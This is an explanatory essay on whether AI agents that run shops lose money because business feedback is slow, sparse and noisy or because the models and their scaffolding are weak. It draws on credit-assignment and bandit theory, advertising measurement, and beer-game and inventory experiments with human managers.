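# Slow business results and quick test scores as feedback for AI agents

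## What a test tells an agent and what a business tells it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps without a person prompting each one. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces more text. Some of what it produces is a command to a tool, which might run a program, send an email or change a price, and the result comes back to the model as new text. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

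Agents have run real shops since 2025, and some, including the one in Anthropic's office, have sold goods below cost, turned down profitable offers and lost money. Similar models score well on tests that are graded immediately. One possible explanation is slow feedback, since a programming test is graded in seconds, while a wrong price may not show up in a shop's results for a month. Another is that the agents may be bad at business however quickly the results come in.

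### What an agent carries from one day to the next

A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window fills quickly because it holds every message, every file the model reads and the output of every command, as Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent. Models recall details less reliably as the window fills. An agent that runs a shop for months will generate far more text than fits.

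Developers have two common remedies. In compaction, the model summarizes its history when the window is nearly full, then continues in a new window that starts with the summary. Anthropic's guide warns that a summary can drop a detail whose importance only becomes clear later. In a business, for example, a delivery charge mentioned in March may not matter until April. In the other remedy, the agent writes notes in files outside the window and reads them back when it needs them. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the manual for one such system, lists commands for creating, viewing, editing and deleting these files. The system's standard instruction tells the model to check its notes before doing anything else and to assume that it could lose any progress it has not written down. Scaffolding is the term for the prompts, tools, memory and procedures that developers build around a model.

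Notes matter this much because the model normally does not change while it works. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its responses, stay as they were when the developer released it. As a result, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem write in *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent that resolves a difficult request today has to work out the solution again when the same request arrives tomorrow. (They work for a company that sells memory for agents, but the point is not controversial.) Changing the weights takes computing power, can damage skills the model already has, and requires new safety checks. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that people cannot easily find where in the weights a fact is stored, or remove it, and that most agents in use therefore rely on stores that people can read.

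*AI Meets Brain* (2025) sorts a model's memory into the weights, the context window and external storage. A file in external storage affects the next decision only after a tool copies its contents into the window. So if the weights stay fixed, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) puts it, all adaptation has to come through the input. An agent running a shop will therefore change its behavior after a loss only if news of the loss reaches the text the model reads. If the shop loses money all through March and no bank statement or note about it enters the window, the agent will set prices in April as it did before. A human shopkeeper would remember the loss even if nobody wrote it down.

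*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions and can release an updated version every five hours. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model edited its own weights after reading its graded answers to mathematics problems. Both methods depend on quick, plentiful feedback, which a shop tends to lack.

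### A coding task and a week in a shop

Suppose a program miscalculates postage. A developer puts a copy of it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and adds 200 unit tests, each a small program that checks one piece of behavior. The agent edits a line and runs the tests. Ten seconds later, it sees that 198 passed and two failed, along with the expected answer and the program's actual answer for each failure. Each result is an outcome signal, meaning any information about how well an action turned out. Nothing else in the sandbox changed, so any difference from the previous run comes from the agent's edit. The agent can also restore the old code, try a different repair and compare the results.

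Now suppose an agent runs a shop that sells umbrellas. Each umbrella costs the shop $10.50, of which $6 goes to the supplier and $4.50 to a carrier that bills at the end of the month. On the first Monday of the month, the agent cuts the price from $12 to $10. It rains on Thursday and Friday, and the shop sells 65 umbrellas that week, up from 40 the week before. Counting only the supplier's price, the agent calculates that profit rose from $240 to $260, so the cut looks like a modest success. With delivery included, the shop went from a $60 profit to a $32.50 loss.

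That same week, a hotel offers to buy 100 umbrellas at $12 each. The agent declines, saying it keeps its stock for walk-in customers.

Delay is the time between a decision and the result that bears on it. It was ten seconds in the sandbox but is about four weeks in the shop, during which the agent goes on selling at a loss and may well order more umbrellas. When the bill arrives, it covers everything the carrier brought that month and contains nothing about prices, so somebody has to connect it with a decision made on a Monday weeks earlier. Working out which earlier decision caused a later result is called credit assignment, and delay makes it harder because so much else has happened in between.

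Sparsity means having few results for many decisions. The coding agent got 200 results for one change. The shop's agent may make 250 decisions in a month as it sets prices, places orders and answers customers, and receive one profit figure at the end. If the figure is bad, the agent can't tell from it which decisions to blame.

Business results also contain noise, which is variation that the decision did not cause. Suppose the weather makes weekly umbrella sales vary with a standard deviation of about 20, and the price cut from $12 to $10 actually adds 10 sales a week. The agent could compare average weekly sales over n weeks at each price. If the weeks are independent, the random error in the difference is about 20 × √(2/n), which falls to 5, half the size of the effect, only when n reaches 32. The agent would therefore need 64 weeks of trading to establish, with moderate confidence, that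 the price cut raised sales of this one product.

The hotel's offer is a different problem because waiting does not help. An unseen alternative is what would have happened under another choice, and no record shows it. Accepting the offer would have earned the shop $150, but refusing it left no mark in the accounts, then or later. According to *Learning from Omission Errors*, an undated manuscript about managers, a bad action generally produces feedback, while turning down a good option often produces none, and often there is no record that anyone considered it. Sometimes a competitor's results supply the missing feedback. The investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners can publish a list of successful companies it declined to fund because those companies became famous, but nobody will publish a record of the umbrella order.

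People have this problem too. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman argued against economists who assumed that experience would correct people's errors of judgment. They wrote that effective learning needs accurate and immediate feedback, which managers often lack. Outcomes come late and are hard to attribute, a variable environment makes them unreliable, nobody learns how the other choice would have turned out, and the most important decisions come up only once. Managers may still learn, but in Tversky and Kahneman's view, anyone who expects experience to remove a particular error has to show that it does.

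Faster feedback alone does not solve the problem either. The shop's agent got feedback within days, when takings rose from $480 a week to $650. But takings are a proxy, a quick measure used in place of a slower result, and profit fell while they rose. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls a learning environment kind when the information people learn from closely matches the situation in which they later apply it, and wicked when it does not. By that standard, an agent that learns pricing from a week of rising takings is in a wicked environment.

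### Three meanings of "consequences"

In the claim that agents run shops badly because they face no consequences, "consequences" can mean at least three different things. We would expect an agent to fail in different ways depending on which one is missing.

Feedback can mean a reward in training. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make it more likely to repeat actions that earned a numerical reward. For programming and mathematics, developers can use a verifiable reward, which is computed by an automatic check such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. If the model's weights are fixed, nothing that happens in the shop can train it in this way. If bad decisions came from a lack of business rewards in training, the errors should show up on the first day and in every fresh copy of the model, even with the carrier's rate in the context window. Better reports would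 then help only somewhat, and training on business results should help more.

Consequences can also mean information available during the work, such as the carrier's bill or a running profit figure. If a lack of this information caused the agent's mistakes, the agent should price sensibly whenever it has the full cost in its context window, and its mistakes should cluster where results are late or missing. Adding the delivery charge to the pricing screen should also end the below-cost sales at once, without any training. Tablan and colleagues distinguish a bare verdict on whether a job succeeded from a correction that gives the right answer. A falling bank balance is close to a bare verdict, while an accountant's note that umbrellas must sell for more than $10.50 is a correction, which removes most of the credit assignment for the agent.

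Finally, an operator can give the agent incentives, such as a sales target, a bonus or a threat to shut it down. For an agent with fixed weights, an incentive is a sentence in the prompt, and it can work only by changing what the model writes next. The predictions don't depend on whether the model cares about being shut down in some deeper sense. Tversky and Kahneman held that incentives help people by focusing attention and prolonging deliberation, so incentives prevent careless errors better than errors of perception. They compared errors of perception to a visual illusion, where paying someone to judge the lines correctly doesn't help unless it leads them to fetch a ruler.

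If the same holds for agents, a missing incentive would explain the umbrella loss only if the agent knew the delivery rate or could have looked it up, and could do the subtraction but didn't. A profit target would then improve its prices without giving it any new information. If the agent had no way to find the rate, no incentive would help. A badly chosen target can also do harm. Judged by a revenue target, the price cut was a great success, even though the umbrellas sold at a loss.

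A weekly message such as "you lost $32.50, and the shop closes if the balance reaches zero" gives the agent both information and a threat. If the agent then improves, the improvement alone doesn't show whether the information or the threat caused it.

### Missing feedback, or a weak model with weak tools

There are two competing explanations for the bad decisions. According to the missing-feedback explanation, the agent could run the shop competently if results came soon, often and clearly enough, but it sells below cost because nothing reveals the loss in time. The other explanation is that the model or its tools are weak, so the agent would do badly even with good feedback. It might not work out its costs, it might keep following a poor rule about walk-in customers, or its scaffolding might keep the relevant facts out of its context window.

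The umbrella loss could be the fault of either the model or the scaffolding. Suppose the supplier had emailed the carrier's rate a month earlier. The agent could then have avoided the loss without any feedback, by doing a subtraction before it changed the price. If the email was in the agent's context window and it still chose $10, the model is at fault. If the agent's email tool could not open the attachment, or a summary dropped the line about delivery, the scaffolding is at fault, and a better model might have made the same mistake. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that scaffolding also builds in assumptions about what a model cannot do, which can become wrong when a better model arrives. For example, Anthropic's engineers once added resets of the context window because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared the limit.

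Suppose instead that the rate first appeared on the bill. Missing feedback would then be a good explanation for the first month's loss, but not for the second month's if the agent had the bill in its notes and still kept the price at $10.

The explanations can combine, and probably often do. Slow results may even be what makes a model weak, since developers will find it harder to train on outcomes that take months to arrive than on unit tests. Testing the same agent with better feedback, or a better agent with the same feedback, can separate the causes, but it will not always show how much of the loss each one explains. For example, if the email was there but the agent never opened it, and the bill came late, then either opening the email or showing the full cost at every sale would have prevented nearly all of the loss. Measured by what fixing it would save, each fault accounts for almost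 the entire loss, so the two shares add up to nearly 200 percent.

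## Learning theory on which business mistakes results can correct

Researchers have studied learning from late, rare and noisy results for decades, mostly with learners far simpler than a language model. Their theorems prove limits on what anyone could learn from a shop's results alone, which helps to identify which mistakes missing feedback could explain. The theorems do not show whether a particular agent would have made good use of better results.

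### One profit figure for 250 decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a month of shopkeeping as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the shop, takes an action and receives a reward, which is zero unless money changes hands. The goal, as Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) set it out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is to maximize the expected return, which is the sum of discounted rewards:

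G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. With γ = 1, the return is the month's profit. With γ = 0.99, a $1 charge that arrives 250 decisions later counts as about 8 cents, so training with that setting would give an agent little reason to avoid the carrier's bill.

The simplest method of credit assignment compares the mean return of the months in which the agent chose a particular action with the mean return of the months in which it chose something else. The difference is a correct estimate of the action's effect, on average, if nothing else differs systematically between the two sets of months, but everything else that happened in those months adds to the estimate's variance.

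Suppose an agent makes 250 independent decisions a month, and each one adds $10 to profit if it is good and subtracts $10 if it is bad, so a good choice is worth $20 more than a bad one. If good and bad choices are equally likely, the other 249 decisions give the month's profit a standard deviation of 10 × √249, or about $158. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* gives 16/Δ² as a rule of thumb for the number of observations needed in each of the two groups being compared, where Δ is the difference between them divided by the standard deviation. The rule assumes a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. By this rule, the agent would need about 1,000 months with the good choice and another 1,000 with the bad one to tell them apart from monthly profit. If it saw the $10 gain or loss right after the decision, it would need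 only one observation.

Developers often train language models with a method almost as blunt. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. Every token (a word or piece of one) in the attempt gets that score as its credit. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, that a single wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang estimates that spreading one pass-or-fail reward over 100 turns makes the signal-to-noise ratio for each action roughly 100 times worse than in a one-turn task. A live shop can't use the group comparison because it can't repeat the same month under the same conditions.

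One remedy is to forecast returns. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that point on, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a. Their difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the action's advantage, or how much better it is than the agent's average choice in that state. With accurate forecasts, training could credit each decision with the change it made to the forecast instead of waiting for the end of the month, and the luck of earlier weeks would cancel out.

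Accurate forecasts are hard to get, though. *GraphHCA* (2026) notes that training a separate forecasting model takes a lot of computation at the scale of language models. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to learn values, adjusts the forecast for each state toward the forecast for the next one, so information about a final reward moves back one step at a time. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of updates needed to correct the forecasts grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay.

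Their own method instead moves the reward to the steps that change the expected return. A model learns from completed sequences to predict the final return from the steps so far, and each step receives the change in that prediction as its reward. The rewards still add up to the same total, so the best policy stays the same. In the umbrella shop, a model trained on enough carrier's bills would predict a cost of $4.50 per parcel. When the agent sold an umbrella for $10, the predicted profit for the month would drop by 50 cents, and the sale would immediately receive a reward of −$0.50. Accountants similarly record an expense before the bill arrives. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use the example of a watch repairer who adds the average delivery cost to the repair cost to judge whether a repair is profitable.

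But the predictor needs examples, and a shop that has traded for three months has only three monthly results. RUDDER learned from games and artificial tasks that could be repeated many times. Finer-grained credit can also be less reliable. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that comparing single steps introduces its own estimation noise, so its proposed method combines those comparisons with scores for whole attempts.

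An agent with fixed weights faces the same problem as these algorithms whenever it tries to work out from a monthly profit figure what went wrong, although it doesn't run any of them while it works. It has an advantage over an algorithm that starts from nothing because it starts with relevant knowledge, such as the fact that carriers charge for parcels.

### What delay costs

A bandit problem isolates the effect of delay. A learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Its regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always choosing the best option.

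Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, proved that when outcomes come from a stable random process, delay only adds to regret:

expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × Gᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much option i falls short of the best option each time it is chosen, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of results for option i outstanding at once. Suppose a shop chooses between two prices every day, the worse price earns $30 a day less, and results take 28 days to arrive. At most 28 results can be outstanding, so delay adds no more than 28 × $30 = $840 to the bound on losses, whether the shop runs for one year or ten.

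The proof uses an ordinary learning algorithm that isn't designed for delay. A program around it stores each option's results in a separate queue and passes them to the algorithm as if they had just arrived. If the algorithm chooses an option whose queue is empty, the program keeps choosing that option until a result comes in. The algorithm therefore gets the same kind of information as it would without delay, and the extra loss comes from the choices made while waiting.

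This small loss from delay depends on several assumptions. One is that every result has a timestamp identifying the decision it belongs to, which a carrier's monthly bill lacks. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, studied learners who see only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. They found that the loss from delay is still additive if the learner knows the expected delay or a bound on it.

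The length of the delay must also be unrelated to how good the result is. Sales on credit break this assumption, because for weeks customers who will never pay look the same as those who pay slowly. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, analyzes delays that depend on the reward and may never end. A learner can still do well under some conditions, but at the limit of those conditions even the best learner's worst-case regret grows in proportion to time.

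Demand must also stay stable, because the market may otherwise have changed by the time a result arrives. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies the bound on regret, instead of adding to it, when outcomes can change arbitrarily. For a typical algorithm whose regret grows with the square root of time, a constant delay of 28 days multiplies the bound by √29, or about 5.4. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) likewise reports from later work that the extra regret from delay grows with the length of the problem when outcomes are arbitrary, but not when they are random and stable.

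Finally, in a bandit problem today's choice doesn't affect what the learner can do tomorrow. But a shop that spends its cash on the wrong stock may close before it receives the bill it could have learned from.

Even so, the theorem suggests that delay alone doesn't fully explain long-running losses. A month's delay can explain about a month of selling at a bad price. If an agent is still making the same mistake in the fourth month, then probably the results are too noisy to interpret, they never reach the agent, or the agent doesn't use them.

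### A 10 percent drop in sales

Suppose a shop averages 10 sales a day. It raises a price, and demand falls by 10 percent, to an average of nine sales a day. If customers arrive independently, daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events. Its variance equals its mean.

The shop should sell about 70 items in a week at the old price and 63 at the new one. The expected difference is 7, but the actual difference varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(70 + 63), or about 11.5. The week with the higher price has roughly a one-in-four chance of having more sales. A conventional significance test on the two weeks would detect the drop less than 10 percent of the time.

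For counts, the rule in Columbia University's guide becomes n = 4/(√λ₁ − √λ₂)², where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two average rates. With rates of 10 and 9 a day:

n = 4/(3.162 − 3)² ≈ 152 days

The shop would need about five months at each price, or ten months in all. A real shop would need longer, because weekends, holidays and weather make sales vary more than the Poisson model allows. Higher volume or a larger effect shortens the test. A shop with 100 purchases a day would need only about 15 days at each price, and a shop with 10 purchases a day could detect a 20 percent drop with about 36 days at each price. Getting the sales figures sooner would make almost no difference, because the first shop already knows its sales every evening.

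A manager can choose a price before the results are statistically significant. Suppose an item costs the shop $6, and raising its price from $10 to $11 cuts sales from 10 a day to 9. Daily profit rises from 10 × $4 = $40 to 9 × $5 = $45, so the higher price is better. If the shop tried each price for a week and kept whichever earned more, it would choose correctly about three times in four, and a wrong choice would cost $5 a day. Random variation in sales can therefore explain why small errors last a long time, but it doesn't explain large losses well, because they show up quickly.

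Advertising is harder to judge than prices. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzes 25 large field experiments with major US retailers and brokerages, with a combined $2.8 million in digital advertising spending. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An informative experiment could easily require more than 10 million person-weeks, where a person-week is one person observed for one week.

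*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, shows why these returns are hard to measure. A representative campaign cost 14 cents per customer. To earn a 25 percent return, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person, but sales per person averaged $7 with a standard deviation of $75. An experiment on 200,000 people would miss an effect of that size 74 percent of the time. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even.

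Comparing people who saw the advertisement with people who did not would be worse, because firms aim advertisements at likely buyers. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, mild targeting creates a difference in purchases 600 times as large as the effect of the advertisement. They caution that their figures come from big firms and may not apply to small firms or new products. They also found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spend very different amounts on advertising, which one would expect if results do little to correct their spending. Those firms had human managers and large budgets, so an AI agent that can't tell whether its advertising pays is not showing unusually poor judgment.

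### Refused offers and empty shelves

Waiting for more data helps only if the data contain the answer. Refused offers are an example of one-sided feedback, in which only one of two choices produces information.

Mohammadi (2026), in *Learning to bid and bundle*, simulated an online florist that can pay for search advertisements. If the florist bids nothing, some visitors still arrive, but it doesn't learn how many more would come if it paid. One version of the florist always acted on its current best estimates. When it initially saw only a 2 percent chance that bidding would bring in customers, it never bid, and every season it earned less than half the revenue a fully informed seller would have made. Another version picked one of the possible markets at random each period, in proportion to how likely it seemed, and acted as if it were real. This version first bid after about three seasons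 on average, and so could start learning how many more visitors advertising brought in.

A seller can keep charging the wrong price even while it makes plenty of sales. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) considers a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. In one example, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. At a price of $1, both formulas give 0.5, so the seller could serve a million customers without learning which curve is right. The best price is about $0.78 under the first curve and $1.33 under the second. A seller who always charges whatever looks most profitable for the next customer can settle at such an uninformative price. The paper shows that modest changes to this policy, which keep the seller away from uninformative prices, limit the total expected loss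 to a fixed amount however long the seller trades.

Running out of stock hides information in a similar way. If a shop stocks 10 umbrellas and sells all 10, its sales log looks the same whether 10 or 40 people wanted one. Statisticians call this censored demand. Chen, Jin and Qin (2026), in *The Data Debt of Stockouts*, show that part of the resulting loss can remain no matter how many records the shop keeps.

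In an example from Chen and colleagues, a shop gets either one customer or none in each period. It had the item in stock in 40 percent of periods, and a customer came in half of those. In the other 60 percent it had no stock and recorded nothing. The unrecorded periods may differ from the recorded ones, because the manager may have ordered stock when a forecast, since lost, had predicted busy days. Given how much the example allows them to differ, the overall share of periods without a customer could be anywhere from 25 to 75 percent. With the example's costs for ordering, storage and lost sales, the shop should order at one end of that range but not at the other. A million more records of the same kind would not narrow the range.

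Better records can fix some of this. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) discusses a learning method that needs a lost-sales indicator, a note that somebody wanted an item after it sold out, to keep its losses from growing faster than the square root of time. A shop's agent could add a line to a notes file whenever a customer asks for something out of stock.

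More detailed records do not always solve the problem, even when they include every action and result. Zhang proves this with a small construction, adapted here to a shop. Suppose half the customers are bargain hunters, the agent offers a discount to exactly those customers because of a cue missing from the log, and everybody buys. Perhaps the bargain hunters would have left without the discount, and the others would have bought either way. Then offering everyone a discount, rather than no one, raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 100%. Or perhaps the bargain hunters would have paid full price, and a discount would have made the others too suspicious to buy. Then offering everyone a discount lowers the chance from 100% to 50%. The two cases produce identical logs, so no analysis of the log can tell whether discounts help or hurt.

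Zhang also shows that an agent could settle the question by returning to the same state, taking the other action, and comparing the results under the same conditions. The coding agent can do this in its sandbox. The shop can't repeat Monday with the same customers, but if it has enough customers, it can offer the discount at random and compare those who were offered it with those who weren't.

### Four classes of mistake

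Business mistakes fall into four classes according to what it would take to discover them.

| Class of mistake | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowable by arithmetic before acting | Selling an umbrella for $10 when the shop's files give its full cost as $10.50 | A subtraction |
| Shown by one result | Selling it for $10 before anyone has quoted a delivery rate | The first carrier's bill |
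| Shown only by many results | Charging $10 when customers would pay $11 with little loss of sales | Months of trading at both prices |
| Never shown in the ordinary accounts | Refusing to advertise when advertising would pay | An experiment, or a record of lost sales |

Some mistakes fit more than one row. It makes sense to put each in the highest row that applies, because an agent that could have avoided the mistake by calculation did not need any results.

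Missing business results can't explain a mistake that arithmetic would have prevented. Either the agent had the numbers and did not use them, or its scaffolding did not supply them when they were needed. Training may be part of the cause, since a model rewarded mostly for passing quick checks in other fields may never have learned to work out a margin before setting a price. Sending the agent its bank balance every hour would not directly address that lack of feedback in training.

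If one result would reveal a mistake, the mistake is excusable only until the agent receives that result in a form it can connect to the decision. Going by the bandit theorem, the total loss until then is roughly the loss per decision multiplied by the number of decisions made while waiting.

Missing feedback explains a mistake most convincingly when only many results would reveal it. With 10 purchases a day, even a perfect statistician could not identify a 10 percent fall in demand from two weeks of sales. This limit applies only to what an agent can learn from its own sales, and it could still use other knowledge, such as what similar shops charge. An agent that changes its prices after every slow week is making a different mistake. It could calculate that weekly sales of 70 normally vary by about eight in either direction, so one slow week is little evidence that demand has changed.

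Missing feedback explains why an agent keeps making mistakes that never appear in the accounts, but not why it made them in the first place. For example, if the umbrella shop's agent knew its full costs, it could have calculated the $150 profit on the hotel's order before replying, so the refusal was an arithmetic mistake. The lack of feedback would matter only if the agent kept refusing such offers. If the deal's value had depended on whether the hotel would order again, arithmetic would not have been enough, and after refusing, the agent would have had no way to find out whether it would.

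Selling below cost belongs in the class of arithmetic mistakes only if the agent can see the cost. In the table, the same $10 price moves down a class when nobody has quoted a delivery rate. If the cost depends on how many umbrellas customers return or how many arrive broken, the agent may need dozens of sales to estimate it. A shop may also sell one item at a loss on purpose to attract customers who will buy other things, and the effect is as hard to measure as the return on advertising. The sales log looks the same in all these cases. Some office shops run by agents sold items below cost in 2025, but a report of such a sale doesn't identify the cause unless it also includes what the agent could read when it set the price.

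## Experiments on people who manage with delayed results

For decades, researchers have put people in charge of simulated businesses in which the results of a decision arrive weeks or years later. Many were highly capable, including doctoral students, economists and company presidents. In a simulation, researchers can also test how well a simple rule would have done with the same delays, which helps separate the effects of delay from those of bad decisions.

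### The beer game

In the beer distribution game, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for teaching, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the next business down the chain and decides how many cases to order from the one above. An order takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1 a week. The players may not discuss their decisions, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

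Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, analyzed games in which customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Each player put $1 into a pot that went to the team with the lowest costs. Sterman collected 48 games and kept the 11 whose handwritten records were accurate enough, which left 44 players. Games with very high costs were slightly more likely to contain record-keeping errors, so the remaining sample slightly overstates how well people played.

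The average team ran up costs of $2,028 in about 36 weeks. Sterman also simulated a simple ordering rule that used only the information available to each player, and its lowest cost was $204. He chose the rule's settings knowing how demand would change, so no player could have counted on matching it. But the rule faced the same delays as the players, so delay alone probably doesn't explain the tenfold difference.

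Customer demand rose once, by four cases a week. Retailers' orders then peaked at an average of 15 cases a week, and factories' orders at 32. Orders swing more widely from one business to the next, which is called the bullwhip effect. Most players ran out of beer, ordered far too much and ended up with a glut.

To find out why, Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

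Here α is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. A player with β = 0 ignores each order until it arrives. On average, the formula accounted for 71 percent of the variation in orders. The mean β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players took more than two-thirds of the beer on order into account.

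One factory manager had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. If such a manager is 30 cases short, the formula adds about 20 cases to the week's order. Nothing arrives for three weeks, so the manager adds about 20 more in each of the next two weeks, and almost 60 extra cases are then on order to fill a gap of 30. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes. The real manager's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory's stock later peaked at 69.

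The players wrote down every order they placed, so they could have avoided much of their mistake by working out roughly how much beer was still to come. Delay still mattered, because if beer had arrived at once, there would have been no outstanding orders to forget. Either removing the delay or keeping track of outstanding orders would have prevented most of the loss, as with the unopened email about the umbrella shop's delivery rate.

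After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a curve that peaked at 12 to 40 cases a week and then collapsed, although demand had stayed at eight. They blamed the customers for their losses, and many thought that better forecasts would have helped. Sterman suggests that people may not learn much from results alone if they misidentify the cause.

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, later ran a version in which every player knew the probability distribution of customer demand, and the swings persisted. In a second experiment, sharing inventory figures along the chain reduced the swings but did not eliminate them, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

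### One player with all the information

Beer game players have to guess what the rest of the chain is doing. Sterman removed that difficulty in an experiment described in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989). The 49 participants, who included MIT students, professional economists and several chief executives, each ran a simulated industry that makes capital goods, such as machinery. Their only decision was how much new capacity to order in each two-year period. The screen showed every variable, including orders not yet delivered, and there was no time limit.

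In the third period, demand from other industries rose from 450 units to 500 and stayed there. A player's score was the average gap between the industry's capacity and the production it needed, so lower was better. The best possible score was 19. The average score was 591, or 31 times as much, though it fell to 432 when one extreme case was excluded. The best player scored 78. Only four of the 49 players brought the industry back into balance before the game ended. For 27 of the 49 players, Sterman found no statistically significant sign that they took undelivered orders into account.

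In the game, the industry also had to build its own new capacity, so a large order added to the demand the player was trying to meet and slowed deliveries. When Sterman simulated the average player's ordering habits without this loop, capacity adjusted quickly and did not swing. New capacity still took time to arrive, but the delay was constant and the player's orders no longer changed demand. The habits that worked badly in the game therefore worked well in a simpler business that still had a delay.

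In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), players had to keep a stock at the right level while their own decisions also affected the disturbances to it. Diehl varied the strength of this side effect and the length of the delay. Players did worse when the side effect was stronger, in either direction. Diehl could not show that the length of the delay made a difference, though the experiment may have missed a real effect.

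Knowing how long the delay is may matter more than its length. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, simulated four learning methods of varying sophistication on a resource allocation task. All four reliably found the best allocation when they assumed the correct delay. When they assumed the wrong delay, they learned much more slowly and often wandered between options or settled on a poor one. This fits the theorem on delayed bandits, which assumes that the learner can match each result to its decision.

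### Immediate results and hidden demand

In another kind of inventory experiment, the results come in after every decision. A player orders stock for one period, sees how it sold, throws away what is left and orders again. If each item costs c and sells for p, the most profitable order is the quantity q for which

P(demand ≤ q) = (p − c) / p

Suppose demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100 and items sell for $12 each. The player should order 75 items if they cost $3 each, and 25 if they cost $9.

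People who must order stock before they know demand tend to choose an amount between average demand and the most profitable order. *Decision bias in the newsvendor problem with a known demand distribution* reports that participants ordered too few high-profit products and too many low-profit ones, and that neither feedback nor training corrected this. Slow results and ignorance of the demand distribution can't explain the error.

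Rudi and Drake's *Observation Bias* (2014) used this task to study how players order when they see only their sales and not the demand they failed to meet. A 2009 version of the paper reports that hiding unmet demand generally led people to order less. This worsened their under-ordering of high-margin goods but partly offset their over-ordering of low-margin goods. An operator who gives an agent a record of lost sales should therefore check its orders of low-margin goods, since the added information could increase over-ordering.

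A shop that mistakes sales for demand can order too little, which lowers its sales and leads it to order even less. With demand between 1 and 100, a shop that stocks 50 items sells about 38 on average. If it takes 38 for the true demand and stocks that many, its average sales fall to 31. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes a similar risk in real stores, where software proposes the orders. After an item sells out, employees who read sales as demand may think the proposed order is excessive and reduce it, when they should be careful to order enough.

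Rudi and Drake also separated the cost of ordering too much or too little on average from the cost of changing the order from one period to the next. The changes cost more in three of their four conditions. If demand in one period is independent of demand in the last, a player who changes the order after every result is reacting to random variation, and faster results only give the player more chances to do so.

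### When practice helps

Sterman's beer game results come from single games. Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, ran two experiments in which people played repeatedly and improved significantly. A bad first game is therefore weak evidence that people can't learn the task. Sterman also cites an experiment in which people managed a model of the British economy. With enough practice they controlled it better, although their explanations of how it worked hardly changed.

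Sterman uses drinking as an example of people learning to manage a delay. Alcohol takes time to act, and inexperienced drinkers often have another drink before they feel the last one. Most people learn to allow for the delay because the effects come within hours, the cause is fairly obvious, there are plenty of chances to practice, and hangovers are memorable. Capital investment meets few of these conditions, and learning may take longer than a manager stays in the job. Experience also has to resemble the situations in which people will use it, as in Hogarth's kind learning environments. This is true of playing the beer game a second time, but a shop's first year may be a poor guide to its second if competitors and customers change.

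The content of the feedback matters too. In *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, people managed simulated software projects. Earlier studies had found that seeing the outcomes did not improve performance on this kind of task. People did best with cognitive feedback, which is information about how the parts of a task affect each other and how one's own decisions relate to them, and second best with feedforward, which is guidance given in advance. For an agent, the equivalent of cognitive feedback might be a note that 60 cases are already on their way, instead of a report that costs rose last week.

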